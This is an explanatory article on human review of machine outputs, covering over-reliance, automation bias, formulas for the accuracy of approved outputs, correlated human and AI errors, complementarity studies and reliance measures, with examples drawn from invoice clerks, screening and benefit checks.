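# Over-reliance on AI outputs under human review, and how to measure the accuracy of what people approve

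## What human review of machine outputs is

In human review of machine outputs, software proposes an answer and a person approves, corrects or rejects it before anyone acts on it. Accounts departments handle invoices this way, and doctors, judges and programmers do something similar with scans, risk scores and code. People often approve wrong answers, but the figure most often quoted for such a system is the accuracy of the software, which doesn't include the effect of the person's decisions.

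A company might use software to read the PDF invoices its suppliers send and fill in the supplier's name, the date, the amount and the bank account. A clerk, the *reviewer*, then looks at the screen and clicks "approve". Each box is a *pre-filled field* because the machine completes it before the reviewer sees it. If the vendor advertises that the software gets 97 fields in 100 right, that figure is the *machine-alone accuracy*. But the company pays the amount the clerk approved, even if the software read a different one. The *approved output* is what leaves the process after she has acted, and the *approved accuracy* is the share of approved outputs that are correct. It can be higher or lower than 97 per cent, depending on how many wrong fields she corrects and how many right ones she makes wrong. Similarly, a benefit claimant's payment depends on the income figure that a caseworker approved.

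Medicine has the same gap between what people report and what they need to know. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, note that earlier work had mostly compared stand-alone software with a single radiologist. People who run screening services need to know how the software affects cancer detection, recalls for more tests and radiologists' workload when it is added to a programme in which two people already read every image.

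### What the reviewer sees, and when

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) distinguishes a machine-first workflow, in which the person sees a recommendation from the start and decides whether to accept it, from a person-first workflow, in which the person makes a provisional decision before seeing any recommendation. The pre-filled invoice is an example of the machine-first workflow. In a person-first version, the clerk would type the amount from the PDF herself, and only then would the software show its own reading and prompt her to check again if the two differed. She would have her own answer to compare with the machine's, but she would also have to do the typing that the company bought the software to avoid.

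In radiology, "second reader" can mean two different things. In *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, "second-reader" use means that a radiologist reads the images unaided and then rereads them with the software's results. (In "concurrent-reader" use, the results are on screen during the reading; in "first-reader" use, the software picks out candidates and the radiologist judges those.) Second-reader use in this sense is a form of person-first review in which the same radiologist can revise her initial judgement. Sossavi and colleagues use "independent second reader" to mean software that replaces one of the two human readers in a double-reading programme, so nobody approves the software's output. In most of the designs they reviewed, a disagreement between radiologist and software goes to another radiologist or a consensus meeting, while a simpler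 rule recalls the woman if either reading is positive. Under both rules, a cancer missed by both the radiologist and the software gets no further review.

In other arrangements, a person reviews only some cases. The software might clear the mammograms it scores as very low risk and pass the rest to radiologists. It might also send the highest-scoring women straight to recall, so that radiologists read only the mammograms scored in between. In one Swedish simulation, the researchers chose the cut-off in advance so that about half of the examinations would skip human reading. The Swedish MASAI trial was more cautious. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined whether a second one did too.

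An accounts department can do the same by sending fields with a high confidence score straight to payment and giving the clerk only the rest, such as those from smudged scans. This saves a lot of clicking, but she can't catch errors in the fields she doesn't see. An accuracy figure for the whole process has to include those fields as well as the ones she approved.

In the arrangements described so far, a person decides each case they receive. A person can also supervise a stream of cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual labels: a human *in the loop* approves each decision, a human *on the loop* monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human *over the loop* sets objectives and reviews overall performance. For invoices, these would be the clerk who approves each one, a colleague who watches payments go out on a dashboard, and a finance manager who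 reads the monthly error report.

The clerk and her colleague differ mostly in the default, since a payment waits until the clerk approves it but goes through unless her colleague stops it. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, a critique of the loop vocabulary, count whether a machine acts unless halted or needs a positive instruction among the basic design questions. An organisation can use both arrangements, with individual approval above a certain amount and monitoring below it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also warns that approval of each item turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high, and the clerk may then be giving each invoice less thought than her colleague at the dashboard.

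AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks such as booking travel or changing files, may have no separate reviewer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that these products ask their users for approval as they work, so the user is also the overseer. Chatbot providers give users a milder form of the same job when they advise people to check important answers.

### Over-reliance, automation bias and their neighbours

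Suppose the invoice is for 1,450 euros. If the software enters 1,540 and the clerk approves it, that is *over-reliance*, which means accepting a machine output that is wrong. If the software enters 1,450 and she changes it to 1,540, that is *under-reliance*, which means rejecting an output that is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) uses the terms this way. Identifying either one requires knowing what the person did and whether the machine was correct, and a log of clicks records only what the person did.

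Older research on automation uses the related terms *misuse* and *disuse*. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. For disuse, they describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their benefit.

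*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including evidence that the output is wrong. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines two kinds of error that result. In an error of *commission*, a person follows a wrong direction from the machine, as the clerk does when she approves 1,540 with the PDF open beside it. In an error of *omission*, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, software that normally flags duplicate invoices might miss one, and the clerk, who used to check for duplicates herself, pays it twice. Errors of omission are harder to count afterwards because a missing warning leaves no entry in the records, whereas a wrong amount can be compared with the document that contradicts it.

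Kahn and colleagues describe an accounting case that did not involve AI. A faulty system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches, for embezzlement. Although substantial evidence pointed to errors in the system, its users kept trusting its figures, which meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had committed theft and fraud.

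Over-reliance occurs when a reviewer approves a wrong output, and automation bias is one possible cause. A clerk who approves a wrong field could equally have been in a hurry or working from an illegible scan. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues from a legal perspective that a single decision cannot establish that bias was at work, and that for many decisions it is hard or even impossible to say what the unbiased answer would have been. A count of wrong approvals therefore measures over-reliance but not its cause.

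*Complacency* means too little monitoring, usually because the machine has been reliable so far. A complacent clerk doesn't open the PDF, while a clerk with automation bias may open it, see 1,450, and still approve the software's 1,540 because she assumes it picked up something she missed. Researchers disagree about how separate the two are, and some treat them as overlapping forms of one problem. The difference still matters when designing a review screen, because putting the PDF next to the field may help the clerk who never opened it but do little for the one who did.

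*Trust* is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust influences reliance, but so do workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the machine. A clerk with 400 invoices to clear by five o'clock may think poorly of the software and still approve nearly everything it produces, while a clerk who thinks well of it may check every line because she was trained to. A survey of clerks' trust in the system therefore does not measure how many wrong fields they approve.

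### From control rooms to AI law

Many of these ideas come from older research on cockpits and industrial plants. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer who thinks the operator unreliable automates whatever can be automated, which leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. The main ones are monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. But operators lose their skill at running the plant without practice, and they learn how it behaves only by using it and seeing the results. An operator who has not been running the process also lacks a current picture of it, which takes time to build up. Failures tend to come when something unusual is happening, so the person taking over needs more skill than average but has less. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the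 time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

Watching is no easier, because vigilance experiments found that people cannot keep their attention for long on a display where very little happens. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". Bainbridge called it a more serious irony that the company installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the machine makes decisions faster and uses more factors than a person can, the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.

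This argument has less force for the invoice clerk, at least when she is reading an amount. The PDF is on her screen, she can take another minute without causing harm, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. The argument has more force where the reviewer has no quick way to find the right answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, applies a similar argument to general-purpose AI. An officer using a narrow tool can ask whether the output makes sense in a context she knows, but when the system does the analysis itself, checking it properly takes the time and expertise that it was supposed to free up.

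Lawmakers have adopted human review as a safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents on human oversight, 23 of which were passed or proposed laws. The European Union's data protection regulation restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", Canada requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and Washington State allows certain uses of facial recognition only if people review high-impact decisions. Green objects that these policies assume people can do the job, and that a reviewer who can't do it makes a bad system look legitimate. Wilson and colleagues call the use of human reviewers to sell such systems "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

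The EU's AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias, the only cognitive bias it names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe it is the first EU law to mention any cognitive bias explicitly. Article 14 of the Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a form that lets the person overseeing them understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. It does not specify what share of wrong outputs this person must catch. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

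## How to calculate the accuracy of approved outputs

Approved accuracy depends on the machine-alone accuracy, p, and on two rates that describe the reviewer. The *correction rate*, c, is the share of the machine's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. The *wrong-override rate*, f, is the share of the machine's correct outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones.

An approved output can be correct because the machine was right and the reviewer left the answer alone, which accounts for a share p(1 − f) of all outputs. It can also be correct because the machine was wrong and she fixed it, which accounts for (1 − p)c. No output belongs to both groups, so the shares add up:

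approved accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c

Suppose the software fills in 10,000 invoice fields and gets 95 per cent of them right, so 9,500 are right and 500 are wrong. The clerk corrects 40 per cent of the wrong fields and makes 1 per cent of the right ones wrong. She therefore fixes 200 errors and introduces 95. Adding the 200 she fixed to the 9,405 that stayed right gives 9,605 correct fields. The approved accuracy is 96.05 per cent, about one percentage point higher than before the review.

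An error counts as corrected only if the approved output is right. If the clerk sees that 1,540 can't be right but types 1,405 when the invoice says 1,450, the output is still wrong and c does not increase. Counting her edits doesn't help much, because the log would show at least 295, and nearly a third of them made the output worse.

### When review lowers accuracy

Subtracting p from the formula gives the change that review makes, which is (1 − p)c − pf. Review raises accuracy only if

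(1 − p)c > pf

or, in words, if the reviewer fixes more wrong outputs than she spoils right ones. In the example she fixes 200 and spoils 95.

If the same clerk reviews software that is right 99 per cent of the time, 9,900 of 10,000 fields arrive correct and she spoils 99 of them. The other 100 arrive wrong and she fixes 40. The company ends up with 9,841 correct fields, or 98.41 per cent, which is fewer than if it had paid the invoices without review. She is as careful as before, but she has far fewer errors to find and slightly more correct fields to spoil. Her review breaks even when the software's accuracy is c/(c + f), where c is the share of wrong fields she fixes and f is the share of correct fields she spoils. For this clerk, that is about 97.6 per cent. To improve on software that is 99 per cent accurate, she would need to spoil no more than about 4 in every 1,000 correct fields.

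The formula is exact for any batch in which the three rates are known. Using it to predict results with different software is riskier, because c and f may not stay the same. The errors that remain in more accurate software may be harder to spot, and a clerk who rarely finds an error may stop looking. She may also become more reluctant to change anything, which would lower f.

Break-even also explains why reviewing fewer items can give a better result. Suppose the 95 per cent software produces a confidence score, and the 7,000 fields with the highest scores are 99 per cent right. The company accepts those without review, and the clerk checks the other 3,000, which contain 430 of the 500 errors. At the same rates as before, she fixes 172 errors and introduces about 26, which brings the whole batch to 96.46 per cent accuracy. When she reviewed every field, the result was 96.05 per cent, so accuracy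 is higher even though she reads less than a third of the fields. The gain depends on how well the confidence score separates correct fields from incorrect ones.

So far every error has counted the same, although a wrong bank account costs more than a misspelt street. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) adds money to the comparison. If checking a field costs k, an error costs L, and a field still has a chance r of being wrong after review, then review has the lower expected cost only when the machine's chance of being right is below

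1 − r − k/L

In the original example, r is 3.95 per cent. If a check costs 50 cents and an error costs 50 euros, the threshold is 95.05 per cent and review is barely worthwhile: the company spends 5,000 euros to avoid 105 errors worth 5,250 euros. If an error cost 20 euros, the company would lose money on review. A single confidence threshold for all fields is therefore usually wrong. The rule treats r as fixed, but r depends on both the machine's accuracy and the reviewer, so a company that changes its software has to recalculate it.

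### What happens when planners guess the correction rate

People who plan a review process often have no measurement of c or f, so they assume values. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which offers a method for choosing which items to send to people, assumes that reviewers are always right, with a correction rate of 100 per cent and a wrong-override rate of zero. The paper defends this as a deliberate simplification that keeps reviewer error from obscuring the effects of the threshold and the review budget. The assumption is reasonable for studying those effects, but it implies that more review can never lower accuracy, and the resulting accuracy figures apply only if reviewers make no mistakes.

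A simulation of American food benefits shows how much can depend on the assumption. Under a 2025 law, states will have to pay part of the cost of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) if their payment errors reach 6 per cent of the benefits they issue. This could cost some states hundreds of millions of dollars a year or more. One remedy is for an experienced staff member to check a case before any money goes out. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal audit records of real cases to simulate a version in which a language model reads each file and flags possible mistakes for that reviewer.

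The main scenario has the AI flagging 80 per cent of the errors that are visible in the file, and reviewers correcting 80 per cent of the real errors it flags. Together these mean that 64 per cent of visible errors get fixed. An error that leaves no trace in the file, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned, gets no flag at all. Twenty-seven jurisdictions started at or above the 6 per cent line. Chohlas-Wood then changed only the reviewers' success with flagged errors and counted how many of the 27 could get below it:

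| Assumed share of real flagged errors that reviewers correct | AI flags alone | AI flags combined with risk scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

In the combined version, reviewers check flags in the riskiest cases first and then search the cases without flags. Accuracy falls more when a reviewer fails to fix a flagged error than when the AI misses an error, because reviewers may still give an unflagged case an ordinary check but don't search a flagged case any further.

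The guess about which types of error the AI can detect affects the results more than the guess about how often reviewers succeed. Changing it moves the count for flags alone from 14 to 27. Assumptions about people also affect the cost comparison. If ordinary checks succeed half the time, review guided by risk scores alone typically costs about seven times as much as the combined version; if they succeed 80 per cent of the time, it costs 2.8 times as much. The simulation also leaves out wrong overrides. A fifth of the flags are false, and the simulated reviewers spend five minutes on each of these and dismiss them all. A real reviewer might "correct" a benefit that was right, so the true gain could be smaller than any row of the table shows.

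### Why the two error rates cannot be multiplied

A common shortcut multiplies the software's error rate by the clerk's. If the software is wrong on 5 per cent of fields, and the clerk is wrong on 10 per cent when she reads invoices by herself, the shortcut gives a combined error rate of 0.5 per cent and an approved accuracy of 99.5 per cent. This assumes that her correction rate equals her *unaided accuracy*, the share of fields she gets right without seeing the software's output, and that her wrong-override rate is zero.

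For that to work, the clerk's errors have to be independent of the software's, so seeing 1,540 on the screen must not affect how she reads the invoice. Whenever the two disagree, the correct answer also has to be the one that gets approved.

Independence is the easiest of these to test, and it usually fails because some items are hard for everyone. A clerk will often misread the same smudged scan that the software misreads. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) recalls a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than independence predicts. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the same concern to people working with computer aids. Its model of cancer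 detection on X-ray films focuses on how far human and machine failures coincide.

The size of the effect follows from a standard formula, which Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, apply to people and AI. If the two error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between the errors is ρ, then

share of items both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

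When the correlation is zero, this is the same as multiplying the two error rates. With error rates of 5 and 10 per cent, increasing the correlation from zero to 0.4 raises the share that both get wrong from 0.5 to about 3.1 per cent, or from 50 to around 310 shared errors in 10,000 fields.

Amoei and colleagues give a medical example with invented numbers. Out of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong on 8 per cent, the language model alone on 6 per cent, and both on 1.5 per cent. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5 per cent and the model's is 7.5 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 0.71 per cent of cases, about half the rate in the example. Overall accuracy doesn't show this overlap, because two models can each be 90 per cent accurate while one fails on the cases clinicians get wrong and the other gets those cases right. Amoei and colleagues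 know of no hospital that has published such a breakdown for its own cases.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written case descriptions. Individual physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51 per cent of cases overall, but in only 30 to 38 per cent of the cases that a model had missed, depending on the model. If physicians' errors were independent of the models' errors, that figure would have stayed at 51 per cent. Physicians can therefore correct many of the models' errors, but fewer than their overall accuracy would suggest. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may fail on a different mix of cases.

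Shared training material may be part of the reason. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model trained on text written by doctors may have learned the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Replacing the human reviewer with more models does not avoid the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same items, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of them. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole set. Together, they provided about as much information as two independent judges.

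Two sources that err independently when apart may stop doing so once one sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of diagnosis by Everett and colleagues in which the order of answering varied. The model's list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the cases examined when it answered second, but in only 3 per cent when it answered first. These figures come from a later analysis of only 58 cases, and they show the model following the person. In the usual review process the person answers second, so her unaided accuracy is a poor guide to her correction rate.

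### Complementarity and its ceiling

*Complementarity* means that a person and a machine together are more accurate than either alone. Passing break-even meets only half of this condition. If the clerk in the first example gets 98 per cent of fields right when she types them herself, the approved accuracy of 96.05 per cent is higher than the software's but lower than hers. The company may still accept the lower accuracy because the arrangement saves typing.

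The highest accuracy possible from choosing between the person's and the machine's answers is that of a perfect selector, who picks the right answer whenever either source has it. This ceiling equals the machine-alone accuracy plus the share of items that only the person gets right, or 100 per cent minus the share that both get wrong. The 99.5 per cent from the multiplication shortcut is therefore a ceiling, and it is too high if the person and the machine tend to get the same items wrong. No accounts department has a perfect selector, because reviewers cannot always tell which answer is right. A reviewer can in principle exceed the ceiling by finding a correct answer that neither source would have produced alone.

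Sometimes reviewers have no room to improve on the model's accuracy. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* sorted 40 cases by whether most physicians in a group, and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, had diagnosed them correctly. The model was right on 36 cases, and before the physicians had any help, neither group was right on a case the model got wrong. Choosing the correct diagnosis whenever either the physicians or the model had it would therefore also give 36. With the model's help, the senior group improved from 23 cases to 33, still fewer than the model alone.

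*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found much more room for improvement. The study used 3,957 items from eight datasets, with questions that someone overseeing an AI system might face, such as whether a chatbot is being deceptive, whether a robot's plan is unsafe, or what the answer to a factual question is. The 416 paid online raters gave 35,613 judgements, three per item in each of three conditions (one unaided and two with AI assistance). The most common answer among the three raters counted as the answer of a "committee".

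Unaided committees were right on 62.5 per cent of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right on 65.3 per cent. Only the committees were right on 12.7 per cent of items, and only the model was right on 15.5 per cent. The ceiling for the two combined is therefore 78.0 per cent (65.3 plus 12.7). Both were wrong on the remaining 22 per cent, compared with the 13 per cent expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, still lower than the 0.60 between the errors of Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

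The gap below the ceiling is large partly because of the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 per cent, because there is little to gain when the source is nearly perfect. If invoice software is right on 95 per cent of fields, the ceiling can be at most five points above the software's own accuracy.

In one form of assistance, the model offered up to three candidate answers in random order, each with a short justification, and the rater picked one. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 62.5 to 61.7 per cent. But committee accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on the items that the model got wrong on its own, and rose by 7.3 points on the items it got right. Compared with unassisted committees, the assisted ones gave about 220 fewer right answers on the first group of items and about 190 more on the second. A reader who saw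 only the overall accuracy would have concluded that the assistance was harmless, although it removed over two-fifths of the right answers that could have corrected the model.

The other form of help split each question into smaller tasks and filled in the ones the model was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5 per cent, but on the items that Gemini got wrong it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. Results varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when it is appropriate to treat groups of people differently, but the list of candidates lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. On detailed unsafe robot plans, where a miss matters most, the committees' accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent to 81.2 with the candidate list and 84.9 with the smaller tasks.

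These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues recruited raters for the three conditions in separate rounds, and it is unclear from their records whether they assigned raters at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The comparison also uses the model's standalone answer, which was not always the advice the rater saw. On two of the datasets, the standalone model could search the web but the assistant could not. The 20.6 per cent is not strictly a correction rate, because some raters may have seen a right suggestion on an item that the standalone model got wrong, or a wrong suggestion on an item it got right. Still, the same pattern appeared with two models and two kinds of help, and it is what we would expect if people rely on what they see.

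Committee size also affects measured accuracy, because larger committees vote more accurately. At one stage the data for a set of factual questions included older ratings, which gave the unaided committees about seven members and the assisted ones about three. This difference alone reversed the apparent effect of assistance until Shi and colleagues removed the older ratings. A company that assigns one clerk to each invoice should measure the accuracy of individual clerks, since a vote of three would overstate it.

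Shi and colleagues also tried to reach the ceiling with automatic rules that chose between the human and the AI answer according to how confident each was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better single source. The human or the AI often had the right answer, but none of the confidence measures reliably identified which one.

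Zöller and colleagues had more success with diagnoses. Their software merged ranked lists of diagnoses from physicians and models, giving more weight to sources that had been accurate on other cases. The mixed groups beat individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The physicians had not seen the models' answers, so the study is good evidence for complementarity, but not for the approve-or-correct process, in which the reviewer sees the machine's answer before giving her own.

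### How often experiments find complementarity

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after input from the AI, which is close to the review processes discussed here. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

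The average combines gains and losses. People working with an AI outperformed both the person and the AI alone when the person was the better of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks, with the AI 73 per cent accurate on each. People spotting fake hotel reviews were 55 per cent accurate alone and 69 per cent accurate with the AI. People classifying birds were 81 per cent accurate alone and 90 per cent accurate with the AI.

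The formula for approved accuracy implies that, for accuracy to fall from 73 to 69 per cent on hotel reviews, those participants must have ended up wrong on at least 5.5 per cent of the items the machine had right, and on more if they corrected any of its errors. For accuracy to rise from 73 to 90 per cent on birds, they must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the machine's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. This hypothesis would explain why the same interface helped in one task and hurt in the other.

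Results varied enormously between experiments, so the negative average does not apply to every case. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect. Tasks in which people created something, such as a text or an image, tended to show a gain, but there were only 34 such results and the gain could have been due to chance. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned whether their answers had been right. Most of the experiments gave no such feedback, so they may underestimate what an experienced reviewer can do.

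Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, later used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI. By 26 October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.35). Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, although this is only a correlation across studies. The agents may have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A more basic limit is that only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people improved on the AI.

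The same gap in measurement helps explain why reviews of medical AI are more positive than these averages. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, which covers 140 studies, found that most reported benefits for clinicians working with AI but defined effectiveness inconsistently. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, an analysis of 52 clinical studies, found that AI can improve clinicians' performance but that full complementarity is rare. Clinical evidence on language models is still limited. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) could pool only two studies of diagnostic accuracy, and the result was compatible with anything from a large harm to a very large benefit.

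## How to tell good reliance on a machine from bad

Two clerks can approve equally accurate work while relying on the software very differently. If the software gets 95 per cent of 10,000 invoice fields right, a clerk who approves everything leaves 500 errors, and so does a clerk who fixes 200 errors and introduces 200 new ones. The first clerk may not be reading the invoices, while the second recognises many errors but also changes fields that were correct.

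Researchers use several measures to tell good reliance from bad, and each needs different records. The log usually holds the machine's output and the approved output. A *reference answer*, the answer treated as correct in scoring, takes extra work because a person has to establish it without using the machine's suggestion. A first answer, which the reviewer gives before seeing the machine's, exists only if the process includes that step.

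### Measures that need no reference answer

The simplest measure is the *acceptance rate*, which papers often call the agreement fraction:

acceptance rate = outputs approved unchanged ÷ all outputs

A company can calculate the share of a machine's answers that a reviewer accepts from the log, but this figure is a poor guide to accuracy. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions with 95 per cent accuracy, and a reviewer accepts 95 per cent of its answers and reverses the rest. If she reverses exactly the wrong ones, the final answers are 100 per cent accurate. If all the answers she reverses were right, the final answers are 90 per cent accurate. *Under what influence*, by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, adds that the reviewer may have held the same view before she saw the machine's. For example, a clerk who has already read 1,450 on the invoice when she approves the software's figure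 of 1,450 has not relied on the software.

The *switching rate* deals with that objection by using the first answer:

switching rate = changes to the machine's answer ÷ cases where the first answer differed from it

The switching rate is the share of disagreements in which a person changes their answer to match the machine's. It doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement. Two clerks might each disagree with the software on 20 fields and switch to its answer on 10. Both would have a switching rate of 50 per cent, even if the software was right on all 10 fields the first clerk changed and wrong on all 10 the second changed. Some authors divide by all outputs instead, which gives a much lower figure for the same behaviour.

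For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |machine's answer − first answer|

Suppose an insurance assessor estimates a repair at 1,000 euros, sees that the software estimates 1,400, and settles on 1,300. She moved 300 of the 400 euros between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.75. The weight is the same whether the repair costs 1,000 euros or 1,400. Because the formula uses absolute values, it would also be the same if she had moved away from the advice, to 700. The measure becomes unstable when the two estimates are close together and is undefined when they are equal. It also only suits questions where a compromise makes sense. If a clerk reads 1,450 on an invoice and the software reads 1,540, the halfway figure of 1,495 is almost certainly wrong.

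### Over-reliance and under-reliance rates

With reference answers, a company can count the two kinds of mistake separately:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

under-reliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

If the software gets 500 of 10,000 fields wrong and the clerk accepts 300 of those errors, her over-reliance rate is 60 per cent. Dividing by all 10,000 fields would give 3 per cent, so anyone who reports the rate should state the denominator. The over-reliance rate and the correction rate add up to 100 per cent only if she replaces every wrong output she rejects with a right one.

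These rates can be calculated without a first answer, so they are practical for ordinary review, where the machine's output is on the screen from the start. But without a first answer, they can also include errors the machine did not cause. If a smudged scan would have led the clerk to read 1,540 anyway, her approval of the software's 1,540 counts as over-reliance even though the software did not change her answer.

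### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that removes this overlap. As Raees and Papangelis explain, the pair covers only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ and one of them is right:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

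Suppose a reviewer answers a set of yes-or-no questions and disagrees with the machine on 60 of them:

| First answer | Advice | Cases | What the reviewer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 40 | Switched on 30, held on 10 | Relative AI reliance = 0.75 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Held on 8, switched on 12 | Relative self-reliance = 0.40 |

The two figures have to be read together, since a person who always switches scores 1 and 0, and a person who never switches scores 0 and 1. Someone who decides by tossing a coin, even a weighted one, scores about 1 in total. This reviewer was only slightly selective. She switched on 75 per cent of the right advice and 60 per cent of the wrong advice, so her figures add up to 1.15.

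Her accuracy still improved, because she gained 30 right answers and lost 12. With the same two rates, it would have fallen if the machine had been right in only 20 of the disagreements and she had been right in 40, because she would have gained 15 right answers and lost 24. The two rates describe how she responds to advice, but their effect on accuracy also depends on how often each of them is right when she and the machine disagree.

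Small numbers are a practical problem too. With only 20 cases where the person is right and the software is wrong, a relative self-reliance of 0.40 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.2 to 0.6. Such cases are scarce when the software is good. If a clerk is right on 90 per cent of fields, the software is right on 95 per cent, and their errors are independent, there would be only 45 such cases in 1,000. There would be fewer if they tend to fail on the same fields.

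Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Thirteen measured over-reliance, eight under-reliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The review excluded experiments that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it probably understates how common those simpler measures are. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested novices, and seven used a simulated AI. Twenty included a step in which people answered before seeing the advice. Measures based on first answers require this step, but most pre-filled forms lack it. The results may therefore not carry over to experienced clerks who see the software's answer first.

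### How well a reviewer separates right outputs from wrong ones

A reviewer can miss errors because right and wrong outputs look alike to her, or because she needs a lot of evidence before she will reject anything. Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1950s, separates the two. In a review process, the "signal" is an error. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects and F the share of right outputs that she rejects. Then

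sensitivity (d′) = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal, or bell-shaped, curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. For example, z is 0 for 50 per cent and about 1 for 84 per cent. A sensitivity of zero means the reviewer rejects right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A high criterion means she rejects very few outputs.

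Consider two reviewers of yes-or-no answers, where overriding a wrong answer always makes it right and overriding a right one always makes it wrong. Anna rejects 40 per cent of wrong answers and 1 per cent of right ones. Beth rejects 70 per cent and 6 per cent. Both have a sensitivity of about 2.1, so they are equally good at telling right from wrong, but Beth is readier to reject. Which of them the company should prefer depends on the machine:

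| Per 10,000 answers | Anna fixes | Anna spoils | Net | Beth fixes | Beth spoils | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine is 95% accurate | 200 | 95 | +105 | 350 | 570 | −220 |
| Machine is 80% accurate | 800 | 80 | +720 | 1,400 | 480 | +920 |

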